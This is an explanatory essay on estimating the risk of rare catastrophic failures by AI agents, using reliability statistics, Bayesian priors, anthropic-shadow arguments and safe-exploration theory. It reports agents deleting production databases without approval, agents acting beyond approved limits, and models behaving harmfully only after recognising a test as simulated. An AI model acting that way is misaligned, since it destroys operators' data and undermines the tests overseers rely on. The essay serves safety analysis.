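# Learning about AI hazards that show themselves only by causing a catastrophe

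## What it means for a hazard to be visible only when it is triggered

Some unsafe behaviours of a system give its operators no direct sign until they cause a catastrophe. Before then, a system with the hazard and one without it can have identical records. Nuclear power and aviation have faced this problem for decades. AI developers now face it too, because AI agents (programs built on a language model that run commands, edit files and send messages, often without a person approving each step) have access to systems where one command can do lasting damage. Nobody can responsibly wait for such failures to happen in order to count them, so any estimate of their frequency has to come from other evidence.

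*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes an anonymised case of such a hazard. Three developers on one team had switched off the prompt that asks a person to approve each command an AI agent runs, because the interruptions slowed their work. Their machines also held credentials for the company's production databases. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents sent production systems a DROP TABLE command, which deletes a table and everything in it. In both cases the table was temporary, and the developer had made it shortly before and meant to rebuild it. The company lost no data, reviewers found the commands authorised, and nobody logged an incident.

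A manager reading the incident log the day before those commands, that day or the day after would have found nothing, even though no control separated a scratch table from a critical one. Salomon and colleagues make no claim about how common this arrangement is, but parts of it are not unusual. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of the company's coding agent let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and that users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%.

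According to the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, a coding agent on a routine task tried to fix a credential mismatch by deleting the company's production database, which also deleted the backups (Farrant, 2026, *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*). The outage lasted more than 30 hours. Two days after the deletion, the founder confirmed that the data had been recovered, so the harm was not irreversible. Anyone counting catastrophes must first decide whether the word covers every such deletion or only those that can't be undone.

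### Graded and binary signals

A thermometer on a pressure vessel gives a graded signal. If the vessel is safe below 300 degrees and the week's readings are 210, 225 and 240, the operator can see the margin shrinking and act well before anything breaks. A device that registers only whether the vessel has burst would read "no" all three times, just as it would if the vessel had stayed at 90 degrees. Such a device gives a *binary catastrophic signal*, which shows whether the catastrophe happened but not how close it came to happening.

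Replacing numeric safety readings with labels of "safe" and "unsafe" loses more information than it may seem to. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) illustrates this with a system whose state is a position on a line, safe on one side of an unknown point and unsafe on the other. If the learner receives numeric readings and knows that safety changes linearly with position, it can fit a line through them, even if they are noisy, and only positions near the crossing point stay in doubt. If it receives only labels, even without noise, every position between the last safe observation and the first unsafe one stays in doubt. Real catastrophes leave more in doubt than this example does, because all the labels are "safe". With no unsafe observation to limit the uncertain range, everything beyond the last safe observation is in doubt.

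*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) considers whether a developer could construct a graded signal for language model failures that lack one. Classical work on rare events often defines failure as a score passing a threshold, such as a queue growing too long, and the same score ranks the harmless cases by how close they came to failure. Whether an agent "deleted important data" has no such score. The ideal substitute would be the probability, at each point in a run, that the run will end in the failure. But computing it means summing over every possible continuation, and even for GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards, ten tokens (word fragments) of output allow about 10<sup>47</sup> sequences. At the start of the run, this ideal score is also the very failure probability the developer set out to find. A second model could be trained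 to approximate the score, but there would be too few failures to train it on. If the failure occurs once in a million runs, a million ordinary runs supply about one example.

Ordinary trial and error depends on small errors that a learner can survive and correct. If the only signal is whether a catastrophe has happened, every trial before it returns the same feedback, so the learner can't tell whether it is getting closer to one. The first informative trial is the catastrophe itself. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) shows that a learner with a binary damage signal can identify all unsafe actions in finite expected time, which limits its exposure to damage but doesn't remove it. This guarantee is useful for a robot that can survive some damage, but is of little use where even one failure is unacceptable.

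AI researchers have discussed this problem as *safe exploration*. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda, observed that a learning agent must sometimes take actions whose consequences it does not understand, and that common exploration methods, such as choosing an action at random, do nothing to avoid dangerous ones. A robot helicopter could avoid crashing with a hard-coded rule to climb whenever it came too close to the ground. The rule works because height changes gradually, which gives warning before a crash, and because the designers know in advance what can go wrong. The paper argued that an agent running a power grid could probably fail in too many ways for anyone to write a rule against each.

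By 2026 developers had a practical reason to care about such hazards, because agents were acting for long stretches without supervision. Yang and colleagues point out that a one-in-a-billion failure can recur many times if a billion people run agents. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 security incidents involving agents, 72 of which involved harm in the wild. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) reports that leading developers disclosed between May and September that their agents had acted beyond approved limits.

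### Rates, exposure and unfinished runs

Statisticians who study time to failure in patients or machines use terms that also apply to AI agents. Suppose a company lets an agent retry a failing database update up to 50 times and fears that one of the retries will delete live data.

The *hazard rate* is the chance that the failure happens in the next attempt or hour, given that it has not happened yet. *Survival Analysis Part I*, a medical primer, applies this idea to a patient who has survived to a given time. The condition that the failure has not happened yet matters because the rate can change as attempts accumulate. For example, an agent that has tried all the harmless repairs by attempt 40 may be more likely to try a drastic one than it was at attempt 2.

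*Exposure* is the number of attempts, runs, queries or hours in which the failure could have happened, and it is easy to overcount. Anthropic had its model Claude classify 998,481 tool calls, the single actions that agents take through the company's public interface, and about 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The exposure to irreversible harm from a single action is therefore roughly 8,000 calls. Including the other 990,000 would make a safety record look longer without adding evidence. Even the 8,000 is uncertain, because Claude classified each call in isolation and a sequence of individually reversible steps may still cause irreversible harm.

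If the agent is still trying when it reaches the limit of 50 attempts, the run yields a *censored observation*. The company knows that the run would have needed more than 50 attempts to fail, but not how many more. If the agent succeeds on attempt 12, the run ends there, and success is a *competing event* because it rules out a later failure in that run. *Composite end points and competing risks analysis* gives a medical example, in which a patient in a heart trial dies of cancer and so can no longer have the heart attack that the trial was designed to count.

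Bouke applies the distinction to AI agents, treating completion and safe stopping as competing endings and reaching the retry limit as censoring. If the company trains its agent to give up and ask a person sooner, deletions will become rarer even if the hazard rate at each attempt stays the same, because fewer runs will last long enough to reach a deletion.

### What testers can stage and what leaves traces

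The methods a developer can use depend on how the failure comes about. Testers can stage some failures harmlessly. The company with the ungated databases could build a copy full of invented records, set the agents to work on it and count the deletions. Because those deletions would do no harm, the test could be repeated a thousand times at little expense. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* recommended exploring in simulation, but cautioned that simulators cannot perfectly capture many complex situations.

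AI agents may also behave differently in a simulation than in the real setting. Anthropic encountered this problem in a September 2026 assessment of incidents in which its models had entered real outside systems during security exercises. When the company rebuilt one of the scenarios as a simulation, two newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know what they would have done to a real target. Staged tests also cover only the failures that someone thought to include, and Anthropic acknowledged that its earlier tests had never included an exercise of this type.

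Other failures are hard to stage because they depend on outside systems or on how people react, but they develop through steps that leave traces. A *precursor* is an observed event that forms part of a known path to catastrophe. For example, an agent might pick up a production credential it does not need. Deleting live data requires such a credential, along with several other conditions. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) likens precursors to building blocks of accidents and stresses that they generally occur much more often than accidents do, so they can be counted.

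A *near miss* is a precursor after which little more had to go wrong for an accident to happen. The standard example is two aircraft that almost collide. The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004) puts the boundary at one further event that would have produced the accident, but this can be hard to apply. The two DROP TABLE commands were near misses if the agents picked their target loosely, since a different table name would then have caused a serious loss, but not if the agents checked what they were deleting. An analyst can't tell which from the logs of the commands alone, so classifying the commands as near misses assumes that the agents picked loosely.

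The hardest failures to learn about are those that cannot be triggered harmlessly in a test and have no visible precursors. For example, an agent might destroy data only when convinced that the data was real, and do so with a single permitted command during routine work. Testing on a copy would not bring out the behaviour, and the steps leading up to it would look normal. Investigators would have only the failure-free record and perhaps a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the catastrophe because people think the two rise and fall together. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes a cleaning robot that checks for visible dirt as an easier substitute for a person's judgement of whether the room is clean. The substitute works until the robot sweeps the mess under the rug. Proxies are easier to find than precursors because they only have to vary with the catastrophe, not lie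 on the path to it, but this also makes it easier to be wrong about them.

In that last situation, it may be wiser to reduce the exposure than to keep trying to estimate the hazard. For their case, Salomon and colleagues recommend that agents get read-only access to production by default and need separate authorisation before running any command that deletes a table. Such a safeguard is useful even to a company that has no idea how often its agents would have gone wrong.

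### From the evidence to the catastrophe

No one can observe a catastrophe that has not happened, so all evidence about it depends on inference from something else. This raises three questions about every kind of evidence: what did someone observe, what did they assume to connect it to the catastrophe, and can anyone check that assumption?

Engineers can sometimes discover a mistaken assumption without an accident. A risk model of an industrial plant may assume that two safety systems fail independently. If they tend to fail together, the National Academy of Engineering notes, precursors involving both will turn up more often than the model predicts, which reveals the mistake. At the other extreme, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* examines a common assumption in machine learning, that the mix of inputs may change between training and use while the relation between an input and its correct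 output stays fixed. The paper calls this assumption "untestable" and warns that it could lead to silent failures.

The scratch tables are an intermediate case. Reviewers saw two deletions that matched the intended work. Whether these were reassuring or near misses depends on whether the agents chose their targets carefully, which the reviewers would have to assume. The company could test this by giving the same agents, under the same settings, a copy of the database in which a critical table and a scratch table have nearly the same name. It would then have to find out whether the agents had mistaken the copy for the real database.

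## What a record without failures can prove

Suppose a company has run an agent 1,000 times on a copy of its database, and the agent has never deleted anything it should have kept. This record is evidence against a high failure rate, because an agent that failed in one run out of ten would almost certainly have failed by now. Statisticians can use this reasoning to calculate an upper limit on the failure probability, but the record doesn't show that the agent is safe.

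### The rule of three

Let *p* be the chance that any one run fails. Assume for now that *p* is the same in every run and that the runs are independent, so that one run's outcome gives no information about another's. The chance that *n* runs in a row are all clean is then (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls as *p* rises. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

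(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the limit is close to 3/*n* unless *n* is small. Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularised this shortcut, the *rule of three*, in a medical journal in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. After 30 operations without the complication, the exact limit is 9.5% and the shortcut gives 10%.

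For the company's 1,000 runs, the limit is 0.3%, or about one run in 334. Lowering it to one in a million takes 3 million clean runs. Even that may not be enough for a widely used system. The chance of at least one failure in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so if each query has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, a million queries have a 63% chance of including at least one. If an agent's true failure rate were at that limit, it could pass the 3-million-run test and still probably fail on its first day of handling a million queries.

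The 95% means that if *p* were above the limit, a record this clean would occur less than one time in twenty. It is easily misread as a 95% chance that *p* is below the limit.

The limit is also a poor estimate of the failure rate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such limits compounds their pessimism. Suppose a company tests ten separate failure modes 1,000 times each and sees no failures. Adding the ten limits of 0.3% gives 3% for the whole system. But if every mode had a failure rate equal to its limit, the chance of ten clean records would be 0.05<sup>10</sup>, or about one in ten trillion. Comparing a limit with an estimate can also mislead. An agent with 100 clean runs has a limit of 3%, and one with five failures in 1,000 runs has an estimated rate of 0.5%, but the 3% is a near-worst case and the 0.5% is a best guess.

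### Adding a prior belief

To say how probable it is that *p* is small, an analyst needs a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible values of *p* before the test. Bayesian inference multiplies the prior weight of each value by (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, the chance of *n* clean runs at that value, and rescales the results to add up to one. If all values of *p* start out equally likely, the chance that the next run fails is 1/(*n* + 2). This is Laplace's rule of succession, and for 1,000 clean runs it gives one in 1,002.

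Equal weights are one of several choices that look neutral. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that puts more weight near zero and one, gives an estimate of about one in 2,002 for the same record. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that supposedly uninformative priors can lead to conflicting advice when there have been no failures, and recommends a prior that reflects what the analyst knows.

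Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, analyzed the same problem for software that runs continuously. If all failure rates are equally likely beforehand, a program that has run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without failure has a *t*<sub>0</sub>/(*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*) chance of surviving another *t* hours. After a thousand hours without failure, it has only an even chance of surviving another thousand, and a 99% chance of surviving only about ten more. Littlewood and Strigini also tried a different way of representing ignorance, which works well when the data include some failures. With no failures, it yields a distribution whose total probability is infinite, so it can't predict anything.

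### Why testing alone cannot certify very rare failures

Civil aviation requires fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this is reasonable, since a critical system that only just met the requirement would still have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. But under their vague prior, an engineer would have to observe a billion hours (about 114,000 years) without failure before giving the system a 50% chance of running another billion hours without failure.

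A stronger prior shortens the test, but then most of the confidence comes from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini asked what an engineer would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after only 1,000 hours without a failure, that a program had a 50% chance of running a million more without one. In one of the priors that gave this result, the chance of running a million hours without a failure was already 45.8% before the test, and the test raised it to 50%.

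In the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take, on average, to see one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It would take more than a million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies tested at once.

Butler and Finelli argue that engineers can't avoid such tests by combining several less reliable programs, because nobody can establish that the programs fail independently. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, they will fail together only once in 10 billion hours. But suppose they really fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and engineers who took this as proof of independence would underestimate the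 risk a thousandfold. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. One reason, Littlewood and Strigini suggest, is that some inputs are hard for every version. Some inputs may likewise be hard for both an AI agent and the model that monitors it, so a developer can't simply multiply their failure rates.

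Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. Other doubts then become more important, such as whether the simulation is faithful and whether each run is correctly classified as a success or failure. An AI developer can run an agent on copies of a database millions of times, but if the automated grader always overlooks a certain kind of deletion, more runs won't reveal it.

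Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what engineers can demonstrate, since this depends on the system and the evidence. In their earlier paper, they described how engineers can avoid the problem by designing the software's surroundings so that the software doesn't need to be so reliable. Under British nuclear guidance at the time, engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so separate safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the protection.

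### Conservative Bayesian inference

If a conclusion depends mostly on a strong prior, someone has to defend that prior. Experts can rarely justify a whole distribution over *p*, but they may be able to justify one statement about it, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, the example in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). *Conservative Bayesian inference* uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the most pessimistic conclusion. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) was an early step in this direction, and *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) dealt with confidence that a program contains no faults at all.

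A simple case shows how this can help. Suppose engineers are 50% sure that a program has no fault that could cause the failure, and have no idea how often it would fail if it had one. They see *n* clean runs and want to know the chance that the next *n* will also be clean. Let *x* be the chance that a faulty program passes *n* runs, so that its chance of passing 2*n* runs is *x*<sup>2</sup>. The answer is then

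(0.5 + 0.5*x*<sup>2</sup>) / (0.5 + 0.5*x*) = (1 + *x*<sup>2</sup>) / (1 + *x*)

If the fault causes failures often, *x* is near zero and the test would probably have exposed it. If it causes them extremely rarely, *x* is near one and the next *n* runs will probably be clean anyway. The worst case is in between, at *x* ≈ 0.41, where the chance of another *n* clean runs is 83%. The engineers can therefore claim at least an 83% chance, compared with 50% under the vague prior. The chance they can claim never falls below 50%, however many further runs they consider, whereas under the vague prior it falls towards zero.

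The benefit depends on the initial confidence. If the engineers are initially 90% sure that there is no fault, they can claim a 97% chance of no failure in the next *n* runs, but if they are only 10% sure, they can claim only 48%. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and Flynn, 2019) proposes a variant of the method for self-driving cars, because road testing alone would take an infeasible number of miles. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that the method could reduce the mileage to a feasible level, but only if assessors already have fairly high confidence in the car.

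This answers Littlewood and Strigini only where engineers have good grounds for their initial confidence. They may have such grounds for a database control that refuses every delete command, because they can inspect it and perhaps prove that it works. It seems much harder to justify 50% confidence that a large language model would not delete the wrong table under any circumstances.

### How well the assumptions fit AI agents

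The rule of three assumes independent runs, but an AI developer's test runs are often similar to one another. Suppose a developer gives an agent 20 tasks and runs each one 50 times. If the agent always fails certain tasks and never fails the others, repeating a task adds no information, so the developer has only 20 independent observations. The upper limit on the share of dangerous tasks is then 14%, compared with the 0.3% that 1,000 independent runs would give.

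Failures can also cluster in time. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, distinguish between the chance that a run fails and the chance that it fails given that the previous run did. If the latter is 90%, failures come in bursts of about ten on average, with long stretches of successful runs in between. An agent that fails in 0.3% of its runs would then have a 74% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure, compared with 5% if the runs were independent. A record of 1,000 such runs without a failure is therefore about as much evidence of reliability as a record of 100 independent ones.

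A record without failures may also describe a model that is no longer in use. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* states that test evidence supports a reliability claim only for the version of the software that produced it. Developers replace AI models every few months, so under this rule the record would have to start again with each new model. Zhao and colleagues faced a similar difficulty with Waymo's self-driving cars, whose software changed repeatedly over 51 months of public road testing. They fitted trends to the occasions when human drivers took over, and found the trends potentially useful for planning tests. But this method needs events common enough to form a trend, so it can't be applied to a catastrophe that has never happened.

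Even if a new model is better than the old one, it can be a mistake to treat the old model's record as a cautious guide to it. Suppose the old model had a 50% chance of being harmless and a 50% chance of failing in 1% of runs. A model that failed at that rate would almost never complete 1,000 clean runs, so a clean record would practically prove the old model harmless. Now suppose that retraining leaves a harmless model harmless and reduces the failure rate of a faulty one to 0.1%. The new model is at least as good in either case, but a faulty version would pass the same test 37% of the time. After 1,000 clean runs, there is still a 27% chance that the new model is faulty. A developer who reused the old prior would underestimate its probability of failing on the next run by a factor of about 600.

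Researchers have looked for assumptions under which some of the old evidence carries over. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes several such results for self-driving cars, along with a method called *confidence bootstrapping*, in which a company starts with a small deployment and expands as clean operation accumulates. Staging limits the harm an early failure can do, but under the vague prior it doesn't make a first failure less likely. The chance of getting from 1,000 clean hours to a million is 0.1%, whether in one step or in fifty. A company that instead began with well-founded 50% confidence that there was no fault would have at least a 50% chance of doing so.

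The way people use a model can also change after release. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same software may be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to convert a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for another. Suppose an agent fails only when it has live credentials and no person is approving its commands. If both conditions held in 1% of test runs but hold in 20% of runs after release, the same model will be 20 times as likely to fail on any given run. A shift like this may well happen, since Anthropic found that experienced users let its coding agent run without approvals about twice as often as new users do.

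### When only survivors can keep records

A clean record may also reflect how its cases were selected. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, imagines a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none of them has ever had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence for the diet, because it would be true of any ten living centenarians. If the researcher had instead picked ten young people at random and all of them had lived to 100, the same ten histories would be good evidence. A survey of how AI agents behave in companies that are still in business has the same flaw as the sample of centenarians, because it leaves out any company that an agent has put out of business.

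Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that a similar bias affects estimates of the risk of human extinction. Nobody could find a crater from a 100-kilometre asteroid that hit Earth in the last million years, because nobody would be here to look. The absence of such craters therefore doesn't show that these impacts are improbable. They use the term *anthropic shadow* for the part of history that no observer could find in their own past, and think it also distorts risk estimates for supervolcanoes, nearby supernovae and extreme solar flares.

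In the simplest model used by Ćirković and colleagues, a supereruption occurs with probability *P* during a single period, and humanity survives an eruption with probability *Q*. Among the histories that leave survivors, the share containing an eruption is *PQ*/(1 − *P* + *PQ*). If *P* is 1/2 and *Q* is 1/10, this share is 1/11, so the true probability is 5.5 times what survivors would infer from their past. This ratio grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. They conclude that the historical record should give us no confidence about events that would certainly extinguish humanity.

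Thomas accepts the arithmetic but thinks it answers the wrong question. The factor of 5.5 describes what survivors would see if *P* were 1/2. Survivors need to infer *P* from what they see, and for this they must also count their survival as evidence.

Suppose that eruptions can occur in each of 11 generations, that *Q* is 1/10, and that people in the eleventh generation find traces of one eruption and want to compare *P* = 1/2 with *P* = 1/11. Life would have had a 39% chance of lasting this long if *P* were 1/11, but only a 0.14% chance if it were 1/2, so their survival favours the lower value by about 280 to 1. Given that they survived, finding exactly one eruption favours the higher value by about 4 to 1. Together, these favour 1/11, the frequency they observed, by about 72 to 1. In Thomas's view, the shadow argument is based only on the 4 to 1 ratio and omits the 280 to 1 ratio from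 survival.

The chance of surviving *n* generations with *k* eruptions is the coin-tossing probability of *k* heads in *n* tosses, multiplied by *Q*<sup>*k*</sup>. Since *Q*<sup>*k*</sup> does not depend on *P*, it cancels out when the survivors compare values of *P*. Ćirković and colleagues' own formula for a series of disasters has this form, which seems to me to support Thomas strongly.

Defenders of the shadow could reply that the survivors could not have found a fatal eruption in their past. Thomas answers by imagining an observer on Mars who would have existed whatever happened on Earth. This observer can clearly treat Earth's long survival as evidence that *P* is low. The survivors know the same facts about Earth's history, except that they also know they live on Earth rather than Mars. Thomas sees no reason why this should change their estimate of *P*.

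Thomas expects some philosophers to resist one step, the assumption that people should match their beliefs to known chances even when the outcome affects how many observers there will be. Theories of how to reason about one's own place in the world differ on this. But the shadow argument also relies on controversial assumptions. *Against Anthropic Shadow* objects that it works only for a very specific choice of *reference class*. A person reasons as if they could have been any observer in their reference class. Bostrom had previously rejected the doomsday argument, another argument about extinction, because its conclusion depended too much on that choice.

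If Thomas is right, a history without extinction is evidence like any other failure-free record, and its value depends on its length. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, so the rule of three puts the annual probability of extinction from natural causes below about one in 67,000. Five years of a new technology without a global catastrophe would rule out only annual probabilities above 45%. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) observe in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood…* that with evidence this sparse, the choice of prior matters far more than in most of science.

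## How an agent can learn a limit it must not cross

Suppose a company lets an agent put more and more load on an old production server. Beyond some level of load the server will permanently corrupt its data, but nobody knows that level. Call the maximum load 1, and suppose that the limit is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If the server has run safely at level *x*, the limit must lie above *x*, and the chance of reaching a higher level *y* unharmed is

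(1 − *y*) / (1 − *x*)

Going from 0.2 to 0.6 therefore has a 0.4/0.8 = 50% chance of success. Stopping at 0.4 on the way doesn't improve the odds. The first step succeeds with probability 0.6/0.8 = 75% and the second with probability 0.4/0.6 = 67%, so the chance of surviving both is again 50%. Forty steps of 0.01 give the same answer, because surviving every step up to 0.6 means that the limit lies above 0.6. The 50% comes from treating all positions of the limit as equally likely. Another prior would change the figure, but it still wouldn't depend on the size of the steps.

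### When small steps help

Small steps do reduce the total risk if they lead the company to stop earlier than it had planned. For that it needs a reason to stop that it didn't have at the start, and the safe steps themselves don't provide one. Suppose a working server at level *y* is worth *y* to the company and a ruined one costs it *c*. The expected payoff of aiming for *y* is

[*y*(1 − *y*) − *c*(*y* − *x*)] / (1 − *x*)

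which is highest at *y* = (1 − *c*)/2. If *c* is 0.2, the company should aim for 0.4. The current level *x* doesn't appear in this answer, so a company that creeps up from 0.2 and finds 0.3 safe should still aim for 0.4. It might as well have gone there directly. If it is already above 0.4, it should stay where it is.

Economists study the same choice with unknown tipping points, such as a level of fishing at which a stock collapses or a level of warming at which an ice sheet melts irreversibly. In a model as simple as this one, the best policy is to experiment once, up to a chosen level, and never again. Going slowly is worthwhile if information about the limit may arrive from elsewhere in the meantime, for instance because another company's identical server fails. Going slowly also helps if damage takes time to appear, since one day without damage at 0.3 doesn't prove that 0.3 is safe.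 A developer who can accept breaking many copies can look for the limit directly.

The calculation changes if there is a visible warning before the limit. Suppose the server slows down noticeably whenever the load is within 0.1 of the limit, and the company stops as soon as it notices. The server shows no slowdown at 0.2, so the limit must be above 0.3. A single jump to 0.6 ruins the server if the limit is between 0.3 and 0.6, which has a probability of 3/7, or 43%. Two steps of 0.2 reduce this to 29%, because the company would notice the slowdown at 0.4 if the limit were between 0.4 and 0.5. Four steps of 0.1 carry no risk, because no step is long enough to jump over the warning zone, but the company has a 43% chance of having to stop before it reaches 0.6.

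This works only if the company knows how wide the zone is. If the server really slows down only within 0.05 of the limit, the same four steps have a 27% chance of ruining it. The company also needs evidence that a graded measure such as response time tracks the limit at all.

### Why a learner cannot try everything

In *reinforcement learning*, a learner tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. Theorists judge the learner by its *regret*, the difference between the reward it earned and the reward the best possible behaviour would have earned. A good learner's average regret per step falls towards zero.

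A *trap* is a state that a learner can never recover from: once it enters, it can't make up the loss. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two possible worlds and two actions. In the first world, one action earns a reward of 1 every time, and the other leads to a state where every later reward is 0. In the second world, the two actions are swapped. A learner that doesn't know which world it is in can find out only by acting, and whatever it does, it will do badly in at least one of them.

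Most of the theory avoids traps by assumption. Some of it assumes that the learner is reset to a safe starting point after each episode, and some assumes that every state can be reached from every other. A less obvious way is to compare the learner only with the best it could still do after its own mistakes. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that a learner stuck in a trap then counts as successful, because no other action would earn it more reward.

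Even this lenient standard is dangerous. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study agents that are guaranteed, in any world a computer could simulate, to eventually act as well as possible from whatever situation they are in. They prove that such an agent must try everything again and again. Suppose the agent has stopped jumping from high places to see whether it can fly. There is a possible world that matches everything it has seen so far, but where one more jump would bring the highest reward for ever. To be guaranteed to do well in that world too, the agent must jump again at some point.

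If each attempt has at least some fixed chance of destroying the agent, endless attempts will almost certainly destroy it unless it first loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this loss incapacitation. The proof assumes that no course of action in the real world leads to near-maximal reward forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring. The conclusion holds without that assumption for the agents of this kind that researchers had already designed.

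An agent that acts on a prior belief can avoid this by giving up the guarantee. In an example from the same paper, a familiar action always gives a reward of 1/2. An unfamiliar action has a 50% chance of never giving any reward. Otherwise, it gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The unfamiliar action is worth trying once at the start. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never give a reward rises to 99%, and the agent does better never to try it again. Because of its prior, the agent doesn't keep taking risks forever, but it may never find the better action.

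### Asking for help

An agent can do better if it can consult someone who already knows how to avoid the traps. Kosoy lets an agent hand any decision to an advisor and watch what the advisor does. She assumes that the advisor never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of taking the best action. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the world and the advisor. It takes an action only if the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis the agent still considers plausible. Otherwise, it hands the decision to the advisor.

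If an agent plans 10,000 times further ahead, Kosoy's upper bound on the number of handovers for help rises only about tenfold, and the upper bound on the agent's average regret falls to about a tenth. Some risk remains, because the agent discards hypotheses that have become very improbable and could discard the true one.

Cohen and colleagues designed an idealised agent called Mentee for a much wider range of worlds. It is more likely to hand control to a mentor when it expects to learn more from it. Over time it performs at least as well as the mentor, and its chance of handing over control falls to zero. The mentor must not take any dangerous actions, but it needn't be able to recognise them all, which makes the assumption easier to meet. For example, a database engineer would probably never write a 300-line script that deletes the backups, but might well miss the deletion when reviewing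 one that an agent wrote.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) deals directly with a binary catastrophic signal. In each round, the agent's action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, but the agent never observes that chance. It aims to maximise the product of these chances over all rounds, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. This is a much stricter aim than low average regret. An agent that makes a mistake in one round out of a thousand has low average regret, but over a million rounds it makes a thousand mistakes. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the agent's *total* extra risk, compared with that of a mentor it can ask for help, to approach zero.

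To decide when to ask, the agent relies on an assumption called *local generalization*: if the mentor took an action in a similar situation, it is nearly as safe here, with any extra risk at most proportional to the difference between the situations. With this assumption alone, in the worst case, an agent either keeps asking at a constant rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would certainly have avoided one. But if the mentor's way of acting belongs to a known class that would be simple enough to learn if mistakes were harmless, the agent can bring both its extra risk and its rate of asking towards zero. All of its information comes from the mentor, and it learns nothing from having avoided a catastrophe so far.

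The 2025 paper extends this result from avoiding catastrophe to earning a high reward, for agents that never start over and may never see the same situation twice. Its guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complicated. If it takes *n* numbers to describe a situation, the bound on average regret after *T* steps shrinks roughly in proportion to *T*<sup>−1/(2*n*+2)</sup>. With ten numbers, halving the bound takes about four million times as many steps. It would presumably take far more than ten numbers to describe the situation of an agent in a company's computer systems. The theorem therefore doesn't help decide how long to supervise such an agent, although it shows that safe learning is possible in principle.

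### Caution without a mentor, and with several

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, consider an agent that has nobody to ask for help and can either follow an existing policy or do nothing. If it does nothing, it earns 0 and learns nothing. If it follows the policy, it earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. An agent that always acts on its first input, however unfamiliar, can have an infinite expected loss if extreme inputs are common enough. But if every input is far from anything familiar, even a cautious agent has no safe place to start learning.

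Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut's agent acts only within a trusted region around familiar inputs, and stops acting in parts of it where the evidence shows harm. This relies on their assumption that rewards change at a limited rate as inputs become less familiar, so that the agent meets small losses before large ones, much as the company's server slowed down before it failed. An agent whose mistakes do no harm until one of them deletes the customer database has no small losses to learn from.

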